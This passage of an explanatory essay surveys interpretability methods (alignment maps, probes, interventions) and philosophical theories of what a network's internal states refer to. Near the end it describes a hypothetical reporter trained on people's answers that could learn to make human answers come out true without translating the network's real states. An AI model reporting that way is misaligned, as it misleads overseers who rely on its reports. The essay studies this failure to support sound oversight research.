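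- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the correct answer for every input.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task has an alignment map with perfect IIA. The theorem covers swaps of values that arise from real inputs, which are the swaps researchers normally use.

The proof relies on each activation being unique to its input. The map can therefore work case by case, like a lookup table, and give every variable's entry a number that identifies the whole input. One can then easily look up any variable's value from its entry.

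Getting the right output after a swap is harder. Suppose we want to fit the "one without the other" formula to a network that computes exclusive-or. The base is (1, 0), the source is (0, 1), and we swap the variable "*A* without *B*". It changes from 1 to 0, while "*B* without *A*" stays at 0, so the formula's output is 0. The edited list has one entry from (0, 1) and the rest from (1, 0), a combination that no real input produces. The map can therefore convert it into any unused activation that makes the network output 0. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. There are also far more of them than possible swaps, so *φ* can use a different one for each swap and remain reversible.

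The same construction would work for the "not both" formula. In each case the map computes the answer, and the network only needs to be able to output it.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost always satisfy the second, if we ignore rounding. They acknowledge that the third can fail, since some language models can never output certain words as their top prediction, but this seems rare in practice.

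### Perfect scores for random networks

The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John by naming the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second.

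With a non-linear map, the IIA was 100% for models of every size with random weights, although these models can't do the task. The trained models with 31 and 70 million weights hadn't learned the task either, but the algorithm could still be fitted to them, though less accurately. A researcher who looked only at the IIA would have concluded that the random networks used the algorithm. This kind of intervention therefore needs the same random-network baseline that exposed weak probe results.

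In a second experiment, Sutter and colleagues repeated the task with two pairs of objects. With rotations, the IIA fell sharply at the network's third layer, which suggested that the algorithm's variables were in the earlier layers. With a non-linear map, the IIA was nearly perfect at all three layers, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. The most complex map also reached an IIA of more than 80% on a network with random weights.

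Training did not always find a map. The score for one algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in a single step, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, even though the network's activations seemed to contain the necessary information. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was not powerful enough. In practice, then, either a poor score or a perfect one can result from how powerful the map is.

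### Restricting the map

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. A linear map can't treat every activation as a separate case, so the proof no longer works. But a linear map will miss any category the network stores in another form. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence of such categories, including days of the week stored on a circle and numbers stored on a helix.

It isn't clear how serious this objection is. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) count the circular features as linear because they lie in a flat subspace with more than one dimension. They accept that small recurrent networks can store sequences non-linearly, encoding a symbol's position in the length of a vector and its identity in the direction, but they know of no pretrained large language model in which a variable that affects the output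 has been shown to be non-linear.

Requiring a linear map also doesn't guarantee a single answer. Méloux and colleagues required each variable to have its own neurons, which rules out even rotations, and still found several perfect fits.

Another option is to allow non-linear maps but prefer simpler ones. Researchers then have to decide how much extra complexity to accept for a gain in accuracy. If a linear map scores 90% and a small non-linear one scores 98%, there is no theory for deciding which is better evidence. Researchers who used probes faced the same choice and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never settled it.

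How these maps change during training offers some guidance. The Pythia model with 410 million weights began to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly throughout, even before training began. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, roughly following the model's own accuracy. Training therefore seems to put the relevant information in a form that simpler maps can use.

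This suggests comparing how complex a map has to be for the trained network and for a random one. Sutter and colleagues think the pattern suggests linear representation but say they can't justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so even these maps may have learned part of the task.

### Prediction and control

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and still defend the method. They grant that a network "implements" every algorithm that some map can fit to it, but not that every such algorithm explains what the network does. A good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether the relation within a pair of shapes, "same" or "different", matches the relation within a pair of faces. If the child does this by comparing the two relations, the child should also be able to do it with arrows,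 as long as the child can tell up from down.

Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the names task, and the IIA was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training. A map that works like a lookup table would fail in this way, because it has no entries for new names. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite more encouraging work by Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps. The variables they located helped predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task, such as when a price was in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

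Some researchers go further and say that a description only has to predict and control the model, so it doesn't matter if several descriptions do. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) also questions whether a network must have one true decomposition into parts, since descriptions at different levels of detail can all be correct. But the descriptions "not both" and "one without the other" are equally detailed, and they disagree about whether a category exists.

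Whether this disagreement matters in practice depends on what people want to control. Either formula correctly predicts the output. If someone wants to switch off the "both on" category, the "not both" formula predicts that the output for (1, 1) will change from 0 to 1, but the other formula has no such category. Joshi and colleagues warn that success on one test may not carry over to new situations. For example, after researchers edited a fact in a language model, the old answer returned when they rephrased the question.

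Uniqueness therefore matters less on the pragmatic view, but researchers still need to compare rival descriptions. The view also doesn't directly answer whether a model has a particular category. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that the field still lacks a general logic for inferring mechanisms from experimental results. It proposes a cycle in which researchers revise their earlier claims in response to new evidence.

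### Too many readings or too many mechanisms

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons several descriptions can fit the same network. In *underspecification*, the evidence is too weak to choose between them, as with the neuron that had two possible cutoffs. In *overdetermination*, the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour.

The paper gives a minimal example of overdetermination. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into a left neuron and a right neuron, and its output is 1 if either neuron is 1. If we switch off the right neuron, the left one still produces the correct output, and the reverse is also true. So three descriptions fit the normal behaviour: only the left neuron matters, only the right one does, or either is enough. They make different predictions if we set the input to 0 and force one neuron to 1:

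| Description | Output if we force the left neuron to 1 | Output if we force the right neuron to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the left neuron matters | 1 | 0 |
| Only the right neuron matters | 0 | 1 |
| Either neuron is enough | 1 | 1 |
| Actual network | 1 | 1 |

A preference for simple descriptions would rule out the correct one here because it includes an extra neuron. It also wouldn't distinguish between the other two, since the left and right neurons are interchangeable. The extra interventions rule out both, leaving only the correct description.

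For underspecification, the paper recommends restricting which descriptions count, for example by allowing only simple probes. The same remedy suits an alignment map that is too powerful. Such a map can fit every swap between real inputs, so testing more of those swaps would not reveal the problem. For overdetermination, researchers need to try more kinds of intervention.

The interventions to try are obvious in the two-neuron network, but in a large model a backup pathway may become active only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which edits would reveal it. If several descriptions still fit the network after every available test, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

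## What settles what an internal state refers to?

Long before anyone could inspect a trained network, philosophers of language argued that even complete information about how people use a word, or how the parts of a mind interact, may be consistent with rival accounts of what the word or mental state is about.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist learning a language that nobody has translated before. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", and later tests seem to confirm this, because speakers say yes when asked "Gavagai?" if a rabbit is in view and no otherwise. But whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, and so is a brief stage of a rabbit's life. Speakers would give the same answers if the word referred to either of these.

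Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could point to the ears and then the feet, and ask, "Is this gavagai the same as that one?" If the answer is "yes", "gavagai" would seem to mean a whole rabbit, because ears and feet are different parts. But the linguist must first know which foreign phrase means "is the same as". If the phrase means "belongs to the same animal as", the answer would also be "yes" if "gavagai" meant a rabbit part.

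The same difficulty arises for a vision model with a state that is active for rabbits, because the state could refer to whole rabbits or to their undetached parts. A test can distinguish a state that tracks redness from one that tracks ripeness by using a tomato that is green when ripe. No similar test can separate whole rabbits from their undetached parts, because every picture that shows a whole rabbit also shows those parts.

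### Moving every name at once

Hilary Putnam showed in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that a whole language can be reinterpreted in this way. A small example is a language with three names and one predicate, "is a star", in a world that contains only the Sun, the Moon and Mars. The shifted reading below reassigns each name to the next object and shifts the predicate in the same way.

| | Usual reading | Shifted reading |
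|---|---|---|
| "The Sun" refers to | the Sun | the Moon |
| "The Moon" refers to | the Moon | Mars |
| "Mars" refers to | Mars | the Sun |
| "Is a star" applies to | the Sun | the Moon |
| "The Sun is a star" | True | True |
| "The Moon is a star" | False | False |
| "Mars is a star" | False | False |

On the shifted reading, "The Sun is a star" is about the Moon, and it is true because "is a star" now applies to the Moon. The two changes always cancel. Let *π* be the rule that moves each object, so that a name for *x* becomes a name for *π(x)*. If *P* is the set of things a predicate applied to before, and *π(P)* is the set it applies to now, then

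*x is in P exactly when π(x) is in π(P)*

Longer sentences with "not", "and" or "every" also keep their truth values. For example, "Exactly one thing is a star" is true on both readings.

Putnam's own example goes further. He reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" so that it keeps its truth value in every possible situation, although "cat" actually refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. He defined the new meanings case by case:

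- If some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, as in our world, "cat" means cherries and "mat" means trees. The sentence is true.
- If some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words have their usual meanings. The sentence is true.
- In all other situations, "cat" means cherries and "mat" means quarks. No cherry is on a quark, so the sentence is false, as it should be.

One might reply that "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not cherries, cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to our theory, and that we can reinterpret "cause" as well. David Lewis objected in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984) that Putnam had misunderstood the reply, which is that a word refers to whatever actually stands in the right causal relation to it, however anyone interprets "cause".

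### What structure leaves out

In 1927, Bertrand Russell proposed that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations between things and not what the things or relations are. The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later that we would then know almost nothing about it.

A railway line connects four stations in a row. We can define a relation that holds from a teapot to the number 7, from 7 to the Moon, and from the Moon to Julius Caesar. These four things then have the same structure as the stations. Any four things would do, because a relation in the mathematical sense is just a list of pairs. So the claim that some relation with this structure exists is true of any world with at least four things in it.

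Some philosophers hold that an internal state represents something by sharing the structure of what it represents, as a map does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* suggests that this view could give interpretability researchers new methods. Newman's objection is that a match is guaranteed if any relation counts, just as it is when alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex, so such a theory must restrict which relations count. The Manhattan taxi study did this by using only a linear probe to compare internal states with latitude and longitude.

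A single logic gate can also be read in more than one way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) note in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the table for an AND gate fits any pair of states, such as bright and dim or high and low voltage, and that an electrical panel can satisfy it without representing anything. Suppose the gate's output is high only when both inputs are high. The gate computes "and" if high voltage means "true", but it computes "or" if low voltage means "true", since its output is low whenever at least one input is low.

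### Too many causes

Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem, from *Psychosemantics* (1987), is that correlation alone can't settle what an internal state represents. If a horse in poor light activates a "dog" state, correlation can't show whether the state misrepresents the horse as a dog or correctly represents "dog, or horse in poor light".

Landau and Keren point out a further ambiguity in the chain of causes. A dog affects the brain through a pattern of light and an image on the retina, and the brain state correlates with these as well. In a vision model, the internal state could similarly refer to a pattern of pixels. It correlates with this pattern at least as closely as with dogs, because the model receives only pixels.

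### Theories of content and the tomato detector

Philosophers have proposed several further facts that could settle what a state is about. Each proposal can be applied to the detector that responds to redness, although its designers wanted it to detect ripeness.

Causal theories hold that what a state refers to depends on what normally activates it. Ripe tomatoes usually activate the detector's state, but only because they are red. An unripe tomato painted red would activate it, and a ripe green one would not. Fodor's own solution uses this kind of asymmetry. Horses activate the "dog" state only because dogs do, while dogs would still activate it if horses didn't, so the state represents dogs. Similarly, ripe tomatoes activate the detector's state only because red things do, which favours "red" as what it represents.

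In other causal theories, reference depends on history. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke suggested that a name gets its referent when someone first applies it, and that later speakers inherit the referent through a chain of use. The people who labelled the training pictures used "ripe" for ripe fruit, so on this view the detector's output "ripe" could refer to ripeness even though the state that produces it responds to redness.

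According to functional theories, what a state refers to depends on what evolution, learning or training selected it to do. Fred Dretske's early version, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), counts only what a state carried information about while the system was learning, so that later mismatches can be errors. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* calls his work the most sustained attempt to build representation out of information, but finds a difficulty at this step. Fodor had objected that a horse in poor light would also have activated the "dog" state during learning, if one had appeared. A trained network's learning period is more clearly defined than an animal's, but this doesn't help with the detector, which was already responding to redness in training.

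Ruth Millikan looks instead at the systems that use the state and asks what must be true for them to do their job. If a packing line uses the state to select fruit to be sold ready to eat, it succeeds when the fruit is ripe, so the state represents ripeness and is wrong about red, unripe fruit. Karen Neander emphasizes the mechanism that produces the state. If the mechanism's function is to respond to redness, it has worked properly even when the red fruit is unripe. Training also rewarded agreement with the labels, so a third possible function is to detect whatever the labellers called ripe.

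According to use theories, what a state represents depends on its effects. As Chalmers describes them, a state represents something roughly when it drives processing and behaviour directed at that thing. If the detector sends fruit to shops for immediate sale, this suggests that its state represents "ripe", whereas choosing fruit for a red display suggests "red". If the detector only prints a label, its use gives little reason to prefer either interpretation.

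Lewis added a preference for natural properties, meaning those that group things by real similarities. He argued in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) that reference depends on both how well a candidate fits the way people use a word and how natural it is. This rules out "cherry in some situations and cat in others" and "red until 2030 and green afterwards". It helps less in choosing between redness and ripeness, which are both fairly natural. "Red" fits the detector's responses better than "ripe" does, so the detector's internal state probably refers to redness.

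Donald Davidson argued that the best interpretation of a speaker makes them largely reasonable and mostly right. This principle favours "red" if we interpret the state alone, because every response is then correct. It may favour "ripe" if we interpret the whole sorting system, since we could then see the system as trying to select ripe fruit and reasonably believing that red fruit is ripe.

| What determines the content | Likely content | Is the detector wrong about red, unripe fruit? |
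|---|---|---|
| Present causes | Red | No |
| History of the label | Ripe, for the output | Yes |
| Function of the mechanism that produces the state | Red | No |
| Function judged by what users of the state need | Ripe | Yes |
| Use in further processing | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |
| Fit and natural properties | Probably red | Probably not |
| Reasonable interpretation | Red for the state alone, perhaps ripe for the system | Depends on how much we interpret |

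People who hold different theories can agree on everything the detector does, and that the packer needs a better one, but still disagree about whether its output is wrong about ripeness or right about colour.

### Harding's criteria

Researchers who study networks can't wait for philosophers to agree on a theory of content. Harding therefore takes three conditions that many theories share and turns them into tests. Let *h(D)* be the pattern of activations that a network produces on all the inputs of a task *D*. This pattern represents a property *Z* if:

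- it carries information about *Z*
- the network uses that information to perform the task
- an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent *Z* for some input

Harding presents these as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete definition.

Harding gives the example of a language model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model mistook the noun "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, the researcher could train a probe to find information about parts of speech in the model's activations, then check that removing this information harms the model's grammatical judgments. The researcher could then change "verb" to "noun" in the activation for this sentence. If the model now accepts the sentence, the explanation becomes more plausible.

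These tests share a weakness with the probes they use. Harding argues that iterative null space projection, a popular method for removing information, can't distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from other content that tends to occur with it. Trying to remove "ripeness" from the tomato detector might remove only redness.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an internal state must be able to misrepresent to count as a representation. Harding includes this condition because representation should explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Yetman replies that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so the condition doesn't belong among the criteria for diagnosing representation. He also objects that tying the criteria to one task makes them less general. Chalmers thinks a good theory of content should allow for misrepresentation, but he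 doesn't count that possibility among the facts that determine content.

Geiger and colleagues show why errors are hard to identify even with a good causal description. Suppose a network seems to check whether two faces have the same expression, but it treats one pair with different expressions as the same. We can describe it as checking for sameness and making one mistake. We can also describe it as checking for "the same expression, or this particular pair", which fits the network perfectly but means the response is no longer an error.

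They suggest two reasons for preferring it anyway. Simpler descriptions may make better predictions about new cases, and a larger system may treat the odd response as an error and push the network towards correcting it. The second reason depends on facts outside the network, and there may be no such facts if the network no longer learns from its mistakes.

### Solving for beliefs and desires

Davidson and Lewis both studied a problem called radical interpretation. In Lewis's 1974 version, we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and must work out his beliefs, desires and language from those facts. Davidson allowed his interpreter only facts about behaviour.

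Chalmers proposes a computational version for AI, in which we have to work out what a network believes and wants from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. Karl's case was only a thought experiment because nobody knows that much about a human brain, but we can have nearly all the computational facts about a neural network.

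The aim would be a "thought log" that lists the system's most important attitudes as they change. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgment that a certain queen move gives it an 80% chance of winning, then the goal of making that move. To produce such a log from activations, we would need a theory that connects computational facts to content, and no complete one exists.

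Chalmers expects a successful theory of reference for internal states to combine information (what a state responds to) and use (what role it plays in the system). Information works well for perception, as when a neuron represents an edge because it responds to edges. It works less well for addition or democracy, which no sensor detects. Use works better for such abstract concepts but often leaves several interpretations open. Among current methods, probes mostly rely on information and interventions mostly on use.

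### The same weights with different histories

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes a hypothetical case in which a bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application because an AI system gave her a credit score of 550. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the whole computation, in a network with ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections. She points to the number 13,483 in the middle of the computation and asks what it means, but the bank can't tell her.

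The bank's better explanation is that human assessors had scored millions of old cases and the network learned to reproduce their scores. With other training data, the same initial program could have learned to predict people's political affiliation or favourite films. Cappelen and Dever conclude that we should explain the content of AI systems by the systems' relations to the outside world. Their theory emphasises the causal history of a system's training data, so on their view, studying the internal computation more closely would not settle what the system's states refer to.

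An example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye shows what follows for interpretability. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, which has the same words and grammar as English but very different meanings, and whose members write exactly the same strings of text as we do. A company in each community trains a language model on these texts, with the same architecture and the same random starting weights. Because training uses only the strings, both models end up with identical weights and give identical outputs.

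If history determines reference, the models' words refer to different things. If "the Sun" refers to the Moon in English\*, it also refers to the Moon in the outputs of the model trained on English\*. No probe or intervention could reveal the difference, because every experiment on the models' internals would give the same result for both models. Researchers would have to find out where the training texts came from and how people used the words in them.

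Putnam's Twin Earth is a less extreme example. On a planet otherwise like ours, the clear liquid in the rivers and seas is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knows any chemistry, people on both planets use "water" in the same way, but the word refers to H₂O here and XYZ there.

Chalmers holds that mental states have "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside the system, as well as content that depends on the outside world. Identical networks would share the same narrow content, whatever their histories. He suggests that interpretability researchers can include facts about the environment, restrict themselves to narrow content, or use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" when the relevant facts are unknown. For most practical purposes, that description is as useful as "water".

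Theories that base reference on a system's history have difficulty with a system that has none. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact physical copy of a person. Landau and Keren describe Nicholas Shea's reply that this "Swampman" would at first have states with no settled content, but that they would acquire it as he interacted with the world and learned from feedback. The equivalent for AI would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights. On Shea's view, its states would have no settled content at first, though they would pass every internal test that the trained model's states passed.

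### Making people's answers true

These problems also affect the vault example, where developers train a reporter on people's answers. By one argument, even a reporter that never simulates a viewer and only translates the network's states using its own dictionary could be useless.

In this argument, the translator assigns each word in people's answers to something in the network, and it succeeds in training if the answers come out true under that assignment. The intended assignment connects "diamond" to the network's representation of diamonds. But a scrambled one might connect "diamond" to the network's representation of eggs and change the other words to compensate, like the shifted names of the Sun, the Moon and Mars. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true under some interpretation, and a large network has a great many parts from which to build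 one.

Some scrambled assignments fit the data only by luck, and more data will expose many of them. Suppose a network has 1,000 internal states that are each on or off at random, and people have answered the diamond question for 10 runs. Each state has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all 10 answers, so on average about one will. With 20 answers, the expected number falls to about 0.001. But if the translator can take a majority vote of any three states, it has about 166 million combinations to choose from, and about 158 will match all 20 answers by chance. Limiting the translator's complexity is therefore as important as collecting more data.

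More seriously, the translator might learn a general procedure for assigning meanings to the network's states so that people's answers come out true. It would then do the same for new answers, so testing it on new questions of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Nobody has shown that ordinary training would find such a procedure, but a reward based only on agreement with people does not favor meanings that match how the network itself uses its states.

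The proposed remedy is to train the translator on the work of interpretability experts, who study the network's mechanism, and to track each category from its first appearance in training. Tracking categories this way borrows the idea that history determines reference. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846. If developers know that a network is about to train on pictures of cats, they can watch for a new state that distinguishes cats. They can then give the translator earlier versions of that state, the translator's own earlier interpretations, and the data from before and after the state appeared.

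This would rule out many scrambled dictionaries, because they would have to fit the network's whole development as well as its final form. Ordinary confusions would still be possible. For example, a state that first appears during training on ripe tomatoes may have responded to redness from the start. A category can also change later, as Cammarata's "do it yourself" neuron did. The translator might also copy the experts' mistakes, and could lose track of a category if the network reorganised suddenly.

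### Do a language model's words refer to anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model's outputs have no meaning. On their view, a speaker's intentions determine what words mean on a particular occasion. Suppose someone mistakes a cricket bat for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge her statement false because by "bat" she meant the animal, even if everyone who hears her can see the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that language models lack such intentions, including the unspoken ones people have when they talk without thinking about meaning.

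Part of their evidence is that a model converts "bat" into the same list of numbers whether the text is about cricket or caves. This is true at the input, but later layers of a transformer add information from the surrounding words, so the activations for "bat" differ between the two texts. They also argue that a model stores only information about sequences of tokens, but probes have recovered rough coordinates of places from Llama-2's activations. They could reply that these activations only correlate with places, since an effect doesn't always represent its cause.

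On this account, people can still learn from the outputs by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, readers assume "bats" refers to the animals because that makes the answer relevant and probably true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning".

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model's words may inherit reference from the people who wrote its training data. They compare ants that happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand with a student called Luke, who writes the same sentence after reading a single false sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Kurt Gödel proved incompleteness, so the only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of someone else. Luke has still said something false about Peano,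 while the ants haven't said anything.

Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because Luke learned it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. Many people can't tell elms from beeches, but their word "elm" still refers to elms because they defer to experts. A model's lack of experience with Peano or elms therefore doesn't show that its words fail to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words do refer, since this depends on whether the model counts as part of the language community.

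Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that inheriting a name requires intending to use it as others do. In Kripke's example, someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some intention may be necessary, but think it would have to be slight and unconscious, because young children succeed in referring to things without thinking about language communities. They leave open whether models have such intentions.

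On Cappelen and Dever's theory, a system refers to the main causal source of the information it received in training, whatever anyone intends. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that this can give the wrong referent when people share a name, as millions of people called Muhammad do. If a famous boxer is the main source of the name in the training data, the theory implies that a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

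A word can inherit its reference from a chain of past uses even if no state inside the model is about the same thing. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, says that such a chain doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee proposes that training turns patterns in how people write about each city into stable numerical relations inside the model, which could give the model a derivative form of reference without human understanding. This builds on work by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who set two conditions for an internal state to refer: it must carry information about the thing through some causal connection, and training must have selected it for carrying that information. Interpretability experiments can help test the first condition, but testing the second also requires evidence about how the state developed.
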